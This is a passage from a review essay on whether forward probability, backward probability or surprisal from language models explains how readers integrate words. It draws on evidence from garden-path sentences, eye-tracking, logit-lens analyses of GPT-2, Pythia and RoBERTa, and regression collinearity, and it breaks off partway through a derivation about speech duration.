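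German allows a more direct comparison with dependency locality theory, which is a theory of integration cost. In German clauses that end with a verb, the reader often has to connect that verb to several earlier phrases. Dependency locality theory implies that more of these phrases should make the verb harder to process. Surprisal theory implies the opposite, because each phrase gives the reader more information about which verb is coming and when. Levy calculated surprisal for the materials of earlier experiments and found that it closely matched the pattern of reading times. The English evidence was more mixed, because studies of relative clauses, such as "who the senator attacked", also seemed to support an effect of distance.

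These results don't show when readers use the probabilities. Contextual entropy is a better test of that because it is fixed before the word appears. Pimentel and colleagues tested it on two self-paced reading and two eye-tracking datasets. Entropy helped explain reading time on a word even after accounting for the word's surprisal, and it was sometimes the better predictor. On the following word, where delayed effects often appear, surprisal generally had an effect but entropy did not.

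An effect of entropy is good evidence for anticipation, because integrating a word cannot change how uncertain the reader was before seeing it. But the effect is also a problem for the strict form of surprisal theory. If surprisal determined all the effort spent on a word, uncertainty about that word should have no further effect once the analysis includes its surprisal.

### The argument from training

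The forward account has an extra argument when it comes to autoregressive language models. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the following quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

This is the total surprisal of the training text (strictly, of its tokens), and it does not include backward probability. Training favours combining "walk" with "take a" only to the extent that doing so raises the probability the model gives to later words. The model's output is also a set of forward probabilities. On this argument, integration in a model is a means of prediction, and there is no reason to look for a separate process.

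Levy's identity also holds more securely for a model than for a person, because for a model it requires no assumption about meanings. Multiplying the model's successive next-word probabilities gives a probability for any complete text, so complete texts can serve as the interpretations. Each complete text determines its own words, so reading "walk" changes the model's distribution over the texts by exactly the surprisal of "walk".

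This result concerns probabilities that follow from the model's output. It doesn't imply that the model stores a distribution over complete texts, and experiments must determine whether its hidden states contain information beyond the next word. The result also doesn't imply anything about effort. Levy could attribute effort to changing activation levels in a brain, but a transformer does the same amount of work on every token. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also stress that a surprisal value doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it.

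The training argument therefore shows that integration in a model serves prediction. A model might still have components that only perform integration, just as a reader might have a separate integration process that happens to make later words easier to predict.

### Garden-path sentences

Hale's original test case has become the main source of evidence against surprisal theory. Huang and colleagues (2024) collected self-paced reading times for three kinds of garden-path sentence:

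- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" (someone fed the lamb to the girl)
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm"
- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm"

In each case, readers discover the structure at "remained". Each sentence had a clearer version for comparison, such as "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". According to Yoshida and colleagues, between 220 and 440 people read each sentence, and surprisal from language models predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. Surprisal also fails to reproduce the order of difficulty, since readers slow down most in sentences like the first and least in sentences like the third.

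The shortfall may arise because language models give "remained" a higher probability than people do, in which case better estimates of people's probabilities would explain the full slowdown. Or part of the slowdown may come from processing that no forward probability can account for.

Yoshida and colleagues pursued the first explanation. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences so that reading times estimated from the models' surprisal values came closer to human ones. They then tested the models on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and words in the critical region. The models captured the human slowdowns on these new sentences. They also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before and kept their general language abilities. Training on one kind of garden-path sentence also helped with the other kinds.

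The experiment shows that a language model's surprisal can match both ordinary reading times and garden-path slowdowns. It is weaker evidence that readers' expectations resemble the adjusted probabilities, because the models learned from those same reading times. If reanalysis caused part of the slowdown, training would have adjusted surprisal to match that part too. An independent measure of people's expectations could settle the question, but cloze tests cannot measure probabilities this low. Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could now falsify surprisal theory.

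Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), the last of whom introduced surprisal, take the other route in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*. They again divide surprisal into a belief update and a remainder, and count only beliefs about grammatical structure. Their parser assigns probabilities to the possible structures of "The old man the boat" after "man" and again after the second "the", when it should become clear that "man" is the verb. The predicted difficulty is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" would require similar updates by this measure, although "table" is far more surprising. Zhou and colleagues report that the measure fits garden-path reading times better than surprisal does.

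### Eye movements and rereading

Self-paced reading gives one reading time per word, which combines everything readers do before they press the key. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these stages of reading in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by recording the eye movements of 368 people. The participants read the sentences from Huang and colleagues' study, including the three kinds of garden-path sentence, mixed with 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction.

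Timkey and colleagues obtained surprisal values from 409 language models, including transformers, older recurrent networks and models with built-in memory limits. For each model, they estimated the relation between surprisal and eye movements in the ordinary sentences, then used it to predict the extra difficulty in the others. If the same process operates in both kinds of sentence, the predictions should be accurate.

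They used four measures. Forward reading time is the time a reader spends on a word before moving on to later words. Regressions out is the proportion of cases where the reader goes back to earlier words instead. Regressive gaze is the time spent on the word before going back, and regressive go-past time also includes the rereading, until the reader moves past the word. At the word that reveals the structure, the average increases for the three kinds of garden-path sentence were as follows.

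| Measure | Increase in human readers | Closest prediction from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | 92% | 8% |
| Regressive gaze | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms |

The uncertainty intervals in the first row overlap, so surprisal can account for the whole increase in forward reading time. It misses most of the increase in the other three measures. The gap in go-past time was even wider at the next word, where readers' times rose by 584 milliseconds and the predicted increase was 29. The one clear exception for forward reading time was in sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained", where readers spent an extra 33 milliseconds on the word after "remained" and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 11.

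Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same surprisal in garden-path and ordinary sentences. For words of 12 to 15 bits, go-past time at the following word averaged 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences and 802 in ordinary ones. Any curve that relates difficulty to surprisal alone gives equally surprising words the same difficulty, so a different curve would not explain this gap.

Better probabilities would have to be extreme to explain go-past times. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the ambiguity would have to add about 34 bits of surprisal to explain the lower end of the range. The critical word would then be around 17 billion times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the clear one. The highest surprisal that the same model gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Larger models trained on more text did worse, predicting smaller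 garden-path effects. Yoshida and colleagues fitted their adjusted models to self-paced reading times, so those models have not yet been tested on go-past times.

The success with forward reading time also needs careful interpretation, because the measure leaves out every case in which the reader went back, where integration presumably went worst. Timkey and colleagues report that measures that don't exclude these cases generally lead to the same conclusions, but the estimates are still too imprecise to compare individual sentences.

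They offer two interpretations that fit the data but have different consequences for the forward account. Forward reading time may reflect only how quickly readers recognise a word, with integration affecting eye movements only when it fails. Surprisal would then measure recognition but not the difficulty of integration. Alternatively, forward reading time may include successful integration. In that case, forward probability would account for routine integration, as Levy proposed, and a further process would deal with failures.

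A weaker version of the forward account could still accommodate the rereading. In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Li and Futrell (2024) keep surprisal as the total effort but divide it between two stages. For example, someone who reads "an amusing antidote" may first take the last word as "anecdote" and then register the actual word. Li and Futrell link the first stage to the N400 and the second to the P600, a later brain response, and give each its own conversion rate from bits to response size. Two words with the same surprisal could then have different effects if their bits divide differently between the stages.

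Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. Anomalous words at the ends of sentences always produced an N400, but a large P600 appeared only when readers went back to reread. If rereading depends on Li and Futrell's second stage, the comparison of equally surprising words does not rule out their account. But a researcher would then need to know how the surprisal divides into two parts, which the word's forward probability alone does not show. One forward number would therefore not account for both processes, even though both parts came from surprisal.

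### What rereading can say about a language model

These results make it unlikely that forward probability explains all the difficulty human readers have integrating a word into a sentence. They don't transfer directly to language models, because an autoregressive transformer cannot go back and reprocess earlier words. Any revision of the sentence's structure has to happen at "remained" or later.

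The timing of surprisal limits the inference further. The surprisal of "remained" comes from the model's output at "lamb", before the model processes "remained", so it cannot reflect how the model integrates the word. A model that gives "remained" a moderate surprisal might then revise its representation of the sentence extensively or hardly at all, and the comparison with eye movements would be the same. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that the internal representations of language models do sometimes encode such a revision.

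Revision could show up in the model's later predictions. After "The girl fed the lamb remained", a model that has revised the structure should treat the girl, not the lamb, as the subject of "remained". If the sentence continues with "and thanked", the model should favour "her" over "its" as the start of a phrase like "her hosts". A model that hasn't revised the structure should show less of this preference. This test would use only forward probabilities, but it would compare them after the model has received the critical word, "remained".

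## The case that the measures do not identify a computation

Researchers who favour BTP and those who favour surprisal disagree about which probability explains integration, but both infer a process from a probability. Others reject that inference because many processes can produce the same probabilities. They argue that FTP, BTP and surprisal could all match a language model's output closely without showing how the model produced it.

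### One probability, many processes

The argument uses a distinction from *Vision*, a 1982 book by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr held that researchers can describe an information-processing system at three levels. A computational description covers what the system works out and why. An algorithmic description covers the steps it follows and how it represents information. An implementational description covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A calculator and a person with an abacus can both add 7 and 5, so they share a computational description. But the calculator works on binary digits and the person moves beads, so their algorithms and physical parts differ.

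Many different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made the idea well known in the 1960s and 1970s by applying it to minds. The answer 12, for example, cannot show whether the calculator or the abacus produced it.

Different computations can also produce the same word probability. Suppose that two models both give "walk" a probability of 0.25 after "take a", but Model A weighs two possible grammatical structures for the sentence and Model B weighs two possible topics. The probability alone would not show which of these computations a model used.

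| | Model A (structures) | Model B (topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first option before "walk" | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "walk" under the first option | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "walk" under the second option | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall probability of "walk" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the first option after "walk" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Size of the belief update | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |

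Each model multiplies the probability of each option by the probability of "walk" given that option, then adds the results. For Model A, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. "Walk" has a surprisal of 2 bits in both models, but the update is more than two and a half times as large in Model A. A third model might get 0.25 from a table of counts and have no probabilities for structures or topics to update. If integrating "walk" means updating such probabilities, the three models integrate it to different degrees, and surprisal cannot show the difference.

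BTP has the same weakness, because anyone can calculate it from FTP and the two word counts. A program that stored only those numbers could output BTP values without using "walk" to reinterpret "a".

Supporters of surprisal theory have seen its independence from the underlying process as a strength. In a 2020 paper quoted by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, Futrell, Gibson and Levy call the theory "representation-agnostic" because a word's surprisal measures the work of updating beliefs about any hidden structure, grammatical or otherwise. But Levy's proof is exact only when each structure includes the words themselves, so it does not apply to the bare structures and topics in the table.

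Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that researchers who take surprisal from a language model have already chosen an algorithm, even if they don't know what it is. Replacing one model with another would be harmless only if both computed surprisal in functionally equivalent ways. The models could differ in their training data, but all later processing would have to be identical. Early surprisal theory was more explicit because researchers could trace each prediction of Hale's parser to a stated grammar.

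Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, raise a similar concern about research on how people combine words into phrases and sentences. They use simulation to illustrate why surprisal predicts human data so well and why relying on it alone can be a problem for theories of mechanism. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues follow them and Staub's 2025 review, *Predictability in Language Comprehension*, in distinguishing surprisal, which is a measurement, from surprisal theory, which is an explanation. The measurement can predict reading times well even if the explanation is wrong.

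Despite multiple realizability, outputs can rule out some processes. A table of FTPs gives "walk" the same probability after "take a" as after "paint a", because both contexts end in "a". A model that gives "walk" different probabilities in the two contexts therefore cannot be working from such a table alone. Testing more sentences can rule out more processes, but several will always remain.

The problem is also less severe for language models than for people. Researchers have to infer a reader's intermediate steps from reading times and brain responses, but they can record every hidden state of a model whose parameters are public.

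### Three models on the same sentences

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used this access to compare three models of roughly similar size: the small GPT-2, Pythia-160M and the base version of RoBERTa. In their first experiment, they applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the resulting probabilities with about 52,000 distinct cloze answers that people gave to 3,085 sentences. The match was closest at the last layer in all three models. The highest rank correlation was 0.452, for Pythia.

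The final probabilities of Pythia and GPT-2 resembled each other much more than they resembled people's answers. The correlation between the two models was 0.92, which means they shared about 85% of their variance (the square of the correlation). Pythia's Pearson correlation with cloze probability was 0.425, or about 18% shared variance. If similar outputs implied similar steps, these two models would probably have shared them.

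Pythia's logit-lens curve nevertheless changed gradually, while GPT-2's changed abruptly. RoBERTa's curve also changed sharply just before the output. But all three models typically gave the highest probabilities to the answers that most people had supplied, from the first layer onwards.

The outputs of Pythia and GPT-2 can differ even with a correlation of 0.92. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues calculated the correlation from probabilities, so likely words dominate it. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.00001, the correlation barely changes, but the word's surprisal differs by 6.6 bits. The two models therefore compute similar but not identical functions, and surprisal values for unlikely words might be enough to distinguish them.

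For the second experiment, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues took the opening fragments of 2,398 sentences from the Provo Corpus, a set of short texts widely used in reading research. They calculated what they call lexicality, the share of the logit lens's ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer that appear in a standard list of English words. At Pythia's second layer, for example, the top ten tokens after the fragment about Easter Island include only one word, "course", so lexicality is 0.1. At the last layer, all ten are words. When lexicality was averaged over all the fragments, the models followed three different patterns.

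| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Very low | Rises quickly | Levels off at a high value |
| RoBERTa | High | Falls to its lowest point | Rises again |
| GPT-2 | Fairly high | Rises slightly | Drops just before the last layer, then rises sharply |

Lexicality measures whether the tokens are words, not whether they suit the sentence. At GPT-2's ninth layer, eight of the ten tokens for the Easter Island fragment are words, but ones such as "the", "its" and "all", which could follow "the effects of" in almost any text. RoBERTa's last layer has more specific words, including "deforestation", "erosion" and "drought".

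Some of the differences probably come from the tables that convert hidden states into words. RoBERTa and GPT-2 each use one table for both input and output, whereas Pythia has separate ones. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute Pythia's low early lexicality to its separate tables.

The shared table cannot by itself explain why GPT-2 and RoBERTa differ in the middle layers, because both models have one. The models may carry out different steps there, or they may hold similar information in different formats. Researchers could test this by fitting a separate decoder to each layer, a method called the tuned lens. If likely words then appeared at similar depths in both models, the original difference would be mostly in format.

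RoBERTa's design is better evidence than any of these curves that its process differs from GPT-2's. RoBERTa's hidden states at "take" can depend on the later word "a", while GPT-2's cannot, so we know without decoding any hidden states that the two models compute their predictions differently. The difference also matters for integration, because RoBERTa can use later words to change its representation of an earlier word at that word's own position.

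Two models could also give a word the same probability through different computations if they split it into tokens differently. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* lists the top five tokens from a larger Pythia model after "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Two of them are "h" and "was", which may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". If so, the model's output at "a" favours "h" but does not yet distinguish "hive" from "hornet". Another model might store "hive" as a single token and predict the whole word in one step. Multiplying the first model's token probabilities could still give "hive" the same probability as in the second model.

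### Fit to human data

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that a good match between a model and people is not enough to show which process people use. GPT-2 and Pythia matched the cloze answers better than RoBERTa did, which could suggest that people, like those two models, predict the next word from the preceding words alone. But the three models also differ in training data and other design choices, and any of these could explain the gap.

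In studies before about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately gave surprisal values that fitted reading times better. Later studies of larger models have found that beyond a certain point, greater accuracy makes the fit worse. Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* shows this reversal both for self-paced reading and for eye movements over newspaper editorials.

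Oh and Linzen attribute it to memory. Many readers could not complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but a large model probably could. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Consistent with this explanation, the models' surprisal for proper names is too low to match people's reading times, and the mismatch is worse in larger models. Transformers also have near-perfect access to earlier parts of a text. When a passage appears twice, they can give its words a probability close to 1 the second time, whereas people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody varied the demands on memory.

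*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes instead that reading times for ordinary text mostly reflect n-gram probabilities, which are estimated from counts of n-word sequences. Bigram probability, which uses one preceding word, is the same quantity as FTP. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning that movement even earlier. Brain responses associated with integration come later, so readers may often move on before they have fully integrated the preceding words.

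Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram surprisal from six large text collections and compared it with eye movements in the Provo Corpus. Surprisal based on a word's own frequency or on one preceding word generally correlated best with reading times, and each additional word of context lowered the correlation. This supports using forward transitional probability (a word's probability given the preceding word) in reading research, but it also shows that word frequency alone does almost as well.

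They then followed ten Pythia models through training. At each stage, they measured how closely the models' surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with reading times. The two correlations rose and fell together. For the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between the two series was 0.993 in the Provo data. The general pattern also held for two other model families and for a second corpus, in which 14 people read a novel. Earlier research had placed both peaks at around 2 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the 300 billion that the Pythia models processed in total.

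The fit to reading times does not show that the best-fitting Pythia models calculate FTP. These models come from early in training, but they have the same layers as the finished models and the same access to the whole context. Michaelov and Levy compared the models' output with n-gram statistics and did not examine their internal steps. Any other property that peaked at the same stage of training would also correlate strongly with the fit to reading times. At their best, the neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than n-grams did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the models may be better at estimating probabilities from sparse counts, or may capture something else that affects eye movements, such as how closely words are related in meaning.

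Other human measures favour different models. Larger Pythia models match cloze answers better, even though their output is less like n-gram statistics. *On the scaling relationship* reports that the rank correlation with five-word n-gram scores falls from 0.57 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. Even in the best match to cloze answers, words that three out of four people supplied received a probability of only about 0.25. Michaelov and Levy also cite research in which more accurate models predict the N400 better but reading times worse.

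If a good fit showed that a model used the human process, further training could move the same model towards that process and away from it at the same time. Researchers can avoid this contradiction by linking each human measure to a different process, as Michaelov and Levy do when they link first-pass reading times to shallow, local predictions. But they would then need a theory of what each measure reflects before they compared models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues complain that researchers often treat reading times and the N400 as interchangeable signs of the same process. They add that surprisal had seemed to work well on a popular reading-time corpus whose original release misaligned the times by one word.

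Oh and Linzen want to improve models' fit to human data by making their memory more human-like, for example by training them on less data or weakening their access to earlier words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that this changes the algorithm to match human data, when researchers should start from a theory of cognition. Their criticism is strongest when researchers choose the best-fitting model from a large collection without a hypothesis. It is weaker against Oh and Linzen, because their explanation makes testable predictions. Oh and Linzen propose measuring reading times for sentences about real people and places, and asking the same readers which facts they knew. If the models' memory for facts causes the mismatch with human data, the mismatch should be larger for readers who did not know those facts.

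### Looking for human-like information inside the models

Because surprisal has limits, some researchers have compared people with a model's intermediate layers. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kuribayashi and colleagues that logit-lens surprisal performs better at earlier layers in larger models and at later layers in smaller ones. On that evidence, a large model's final-layer surprisal could fit reading times poorly even though its earlier layers contain probabilities closer to those of human readers.

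Tsipidi and colleagues also found that later layers worked best for logit-lens surprisal in the two models they compared with that result. These were the small GPT-2 and mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. They tested no larger models, so their results support the finding only for smaller models. They also caution that the output table may not decode earlier layers properly.

Tsipidi and colleagues' main experiment did not use the output table. At each of mGPT's 24 layers, the hidden state for a word is a vector of 2,048 numbers. They used regression to predict reading times from these numbers, with penalties to limit fitting to noise, and tested the predictions on held-out data. The table below gives the reduction in mean squared error, compared with a baseline of standard predictors, for two collections of eye movements from people reading English. MECO is a multilingual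 collection in which people read encyclopaedia-style passages. Larger numbers are better within each row.

| Measure | Surprisal | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Provo: first fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) |
| Provo: time before first leaving the word | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) |
| Provo: total time, including rereading | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) |
| MECO: first fixation | 11.1 | 27.7 (layer 2) |
| MECO: time before first leaving the word | 51.0 | 139.9 (layer 5) |
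| MECO: total time, including rereading | 605.1 | 914.9 (layer 3) |

Early layers predicted both early measures better than surprisal did. For total reading time, surprisal did better only on Provo among the English data, although Tsipidi and colleagues conclude that it remains superior for that measure. Results in the other languages were mixed. In Greek, surprisal predicted the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it better than any layer did, and in Turkish even the best layer predicted it slightly worse than the baseline did.

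The comparison also favours the layers, because the table compares a single surprisal value with the best of 24 layers. In addition, the model computes the hidden state for a word after receiving that word, so the state contains information about the word itself. An early layer might therefore predict a short first fixation from the word's form or grammatical class. That would be useful for understanding reading, but it would not be evidence of either prediction or integration.

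In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how abruptly a word changes the direction of a model's processing. He fitted a straight line to the hidden states at the three preceding words, extended it by one step and measured the distance from the end of the line to the actual hidden state. In one dimension, hidden states of 1, 2 and 3 would give an expected value of 4, so the error would be 0.2 if the next hidden state were 4.2 and 3 if it were 1.

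On a collection of stories that 181 people had read at their own pace, this error had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal. Barenholtz divided the words into three equal groups on each measure. Words with low surprisal but a high error took about 0.8% longer to read than words that were low on both. Words with high surprisal but a low error took about 4% longer. The error therefore had a small effect that surprisal missed. (The stories come from the corpus with the misaligned release, and Barenholtz does not mention using the corrected data.)

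He also tested garden-path sentences. Surprisal from the small GPT-2 did not improve predictions of their reading times, but the new error did under some settings. At GPT-2's sixth layer, predictions improved when the line was fitted to three or seven preceding words, but not five. The effect also weakened when the analysis allowed for differences between the 24 sentence items, though Barenholtz points out that this adjustment may remove some of the variation he was trying to explain.

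The size of the change in the hidden state from one word to the next gave conflicting results across models. In GPT-2, larger changes went with faster reading when the analysis included the new error, but Pythia did not show this reversal. A researcher who used it to measure integration difficulty could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

These studies support Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' complaint that surprisal leaves out information about processing. They also suggest that comparisons with people can be informative when researchers examine more than the model's output. But a correlation between hidden states and reading times cannot show that the model uses the information measured in those states. Barenholtz argues that GPT-2 does not use the trajectory he measured. At the sixth layer, the fitted line's direction matched the change at the current word fairly well,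 with a similarity of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. One word later, the similarity fell to 0.10, against about 0.03 for random directions. He concludes that the model recomputes its state from the full context at every word. The extrapolation error might then help explain human reading without corresponding to any step in the model's computation.

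## Can forward and backward probability be told apart statistically?

The case for BTP as a measure of integration depends on regressions in which BTP explains something that FTP does not. Such a regression can work only if the two probabilities vary separately. For a pair of neighbouring words, they vary separately only because the words differ in frequency, and frequency affects reading in ways unrelated to integration.

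### What the two probabilities share

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if words combined at random. In the invented collection of one million words, "a" makes up 2% of the words and "walk" 0.01%, so "a walk" would occur about twice by chance. It occurs 40 times, which is 20 times as often, so its PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

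Bayes' rule links PMI to both transitional probabilities. For a first word x and a second word y:

PMI = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

FTP is P(x, y) / P(x), so dividing it by P(y) gives the ratio in the square brackets. BTP is P(x, y) / P(y), so dividing it by P(x) gives the same ratio. In logarithms:

log FTP = PMI + log P(y)

log BTP = PMI + log P(x)

log FTP − log BTP = log P(y) − log P(x)

The counts for "a walk" confirm this.

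| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| log FTP | 4.322 − 13.288 | −8.966 |
| log BTP | 4.322 − 5.644 | −1.322 |
| log FTP − log BTP | −13.288 + 5.644 | −7.644 |

The difference of 7.644 bits corresponds to the same factor of 200 as before. The association between the two words is equally strong in both directions, so log FTP and log BTP differ only because one word is more common than the other.

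### What a regression can separate

Reading studies nearly always control for word frequency. Suppose a regression includes log FTP, log BTP and the log frequencies of both words, all calculated from the same counts. Any one of the four can then be calculated from the other three. This is perfect collinearity, so infinitely many sets of coefficients make identical predictions, including these two (the values are invented, in milliseconds per bit).

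| Predictor | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| log FTP | −10 | 0 |
| log BTP | 0 | −10 |
| log frequency of the first word | 0 | 10 |
| log frequency of the second word | 0 | −10 |

For "a walk", both sets add 89.66 milliseconds to the predicted reading time. All of that comes from forward probability in Set A, and none of it does in Set B. No amount of reading data could distinguish the sets, and statistical software will usually drop a predictor or report an error.

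Leaving out the frequency of the first word makes the regression solvable but changes what it estimates. Once FTP and the frequency of "walk" are fixed, PMI is fixed too, and BTP can vary only with the frequency of the word before "walk". The coefficient of log BTP is then the effect of that earlier word's frequency. Reading researchers expect such an effect because difficulty with one word often spills over and slows the next. A common first word causes less spillover and also raises BTP. Spillover alone could therefore make people read "walk" faster when its BTP is higher, which is what the integration account predicts. The BTP effect that Onnis and colleagues found supports the integration account only if spillover cannot explain it.

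This applies to coefficients that Kapteijns and Hintz estimated from the self-paced reading times of 71 Dutch speakers. They controlled for the length, frequency and position of the current word but not for the frequency of the preceding one. On their scale, larger values mean less probable words, so a positive coefficient means that people read less probable words more slowly.

| Predictor | Transitional probabilities only | With controls |
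|---|---|---|
| FTP (one word of context) | 0.006 | −0.005 |
| BTP (one word of context) | 0.009 | 0.011 |

Taken literally, the negative coefficient means that people read a word faster when the preceding word made it less likely. The decomposition suggests a less strange explanation. With the frequency of the current word in the model, the two coefficients added together give the effect of association, and the BTP coefficient alone gives the effect of the preceding word's frequency. The sum is still positive, so people read strongly associated pairs faster. FTP gets what remains after subtracting the preceding word's effect from the effect of association, and here the remainder is negative. (The arithmetic is approximate, because Kapteijns and Hintz standardised their predictors and took word frequency and transitional probability from different sources.)

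The variance inflation factor, a common diagnostic, did not reveal this. It measures how much precision a coefficient loses because its predictor correlates with the others, and researchers often treat values above 5 as a problem. The factor for FTP was only 2.9, and Kapteijns and Hintz concluded that collinearity had not affected any predictor in their word-level models. But even a precisely estimated coefficient can be hard to interpret.

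Using a language model's surprisal as the forward measure removes the perfect collinearity, because surprisal takes into account much more context than one word. However, if the regression also includes the frequencies of both words, log BTP and log FTP become interchangeable, because each is PMI plus a frequency already in the regression. Adding either one would improve the fit by the same amount and with the same coefficient. An effect of BTP beyond full-context surprisal could therefore be an effect of local forward probability, which Michaelov and Levy found to fit reading times especially well.

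Some recent analyses already include nearly all the information BTP could add. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) relates reading times to how late in a model's layers the prediction of each word settles. Its baseline includes the frequencies of the current word and the two words before it, and the surprisal of the current word given the preceding one. If these all came from the same unsmoothed counts, BTP would add no information.

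### Ways of breaking the tie

Several common choices make the four-predictor regression solvable without adding any information about what readers do.

One way to separate forward and backward probability (FTP and BTP) is to use raw probabilities instead of logarithms. FTP still equals BTP multiplied by the frequency of the second word and divided by the frequency of the first, but this relation is no longer a sum, so the regression can assign separate coefficients. The separation depends on the researcher's assumption that reading time changes linearly with probability rather than with its logarithm. Much of the evidence on reading favours the logarithm.

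Smoothing also changes the relation between FTP and BTP. Researchers smooth counts so that pairs missing from a corpus don't get a probability of zero, and the simplest method adds one to the count of every possible pair. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the FTP of "walk" after "a" becomes 41 / 30,000, or about 0.0014, and the BTP becomes 41 / 10,100, or about 0.0041. BTP falls to about a hundredth of its original value, and the ratio of BTP to FTP falls from 200 to about three, with no change in the language or its readers.

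Taking word frequencies from a different corpus has a similar effect. If "walk" occurs 100 times per million words in newspapers and 150 times in film subtitles, the two log frequencies differ by about 0.6 bits. Many such discrepancies will make the four predictors separable in the regression, but the estimated effects of FTP and BTP will then be based on differences between newspapers and subtitles.

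Choosing the phrases carefully does not remove the problem either, because FTP and BTP rise or fall together when two phrases are matched on the frequencies of both words, as with "avoid confusion" and "avoid discovery". To keep FTP constant and vary BTP, the experimenter has to let a word frequency vary. For instance, two phrases that each occur 10 times and begin with a word that occurs 1,000 times both have an FTP of 0.01. If one phrase's second word occurs 1,000 times and the other's occurs 10,000 times, their BTPs are 0.01 and 0.001, but the phrase with the lower BTP also ends in a much more common word.

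The same constraint applies to phrases such as "lunar calendar" and "live coverage", which the New York researchers used to separate the two directions. The noun is much more common relative to the adjective in "lunar calendar" than in "live coverage". The brain responses might reflect integration, but they might also reflect the relative frequency of the two words. An experimenter could vary word frequency separately to measure its effect, but could not vary the two directions independently while holding both frequencies constant.

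### Past and future context in speech

Forward and backward probability are less closely linked when the context is longer. In "They take a walk after dinner", the probability of "walk" can be calculated from "They take a" or from "after dinner". Speech researchers call the first forward predictability and the second backward predictability. Unlike FTP and BTP for a single pair, both are probabilities of the same word, calculated from different neighbours. Both still depend on how common "walk" is, but its association with the preceding words is now separate from its association with the following words.

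Future context also has a clearer role in speech than in reading, because a speaker may have planned "after dinner" before saying "walk". Earlier studies repeatedly found that people say a word more quickly when the words after it make it predictable, and that this effect is often stronger than that of the words before it. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) set out to measure the two effects more carefully.

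Other researchers had usually trained one model on ordinary text and another on reversed text, so accidental differences between the models could be mistaken for differences between forward and backward probability. Upadhye and Futrell instead trained a single model, with the small GPT-2 architecture, on transcripts of video calls. In each training utterance, they moved one randomly chosen word to the end and used markers to show which of the other words had come before it and which after. The model learned both to predict the next word and to fill a gap using the words on either side, so it could estimate a word's probability from the words before it, the words after it or both.

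They then analysed 435,795 words from telephone conversations, leaving out utterances in which speakers corrected themselves. They used regression to predict each word's duration in milliseconds from its forward and backward predictability, controlling for its frequency, its number of syllables, the rate of speech, and the speaker's age and sex.

Forward and backward predictability had a correlation of 0.98, so they were barely separable in practice, even though no mathematical identity links them. Some of this overlap may come from the single model that produced both. As a check, Upadhye and Futrell trained separate forward and backward models, whose probabilities had correlations of only 0.85 and 0.83 with the corresponding probabilities from the single model. The single model's forward values were therefore more strongly correlated with its own backward values than with the separate forward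 model's values.

With both measures in the regression, the coefficient for the past was 29.5, which would mean that speakers lengthen words that the preceding context makes predictable. This contradicts earlier research. Upadhye and Futrell attribute the result to the high correlation, and replace backward predictability with what they call relative backward predictability:

relative backward predictability = log P(word | future) − log P(word | past)

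The coefficient for the past then became −3.1, in the expected direction, while the coefficient for the future stayed at −32.6. It may seem that the new measure has uncovered the true effect of the past. But if F stands for the log probability given the past, B for the log probability given the future and R for B − F, simple substitution gives the same result:

29.501 F − 32.576 B

= 29.501 F − 32.576 (R + F)

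= (29.501 − 32.576) F − 32.576 R

= −3.075 F − 32.576 R

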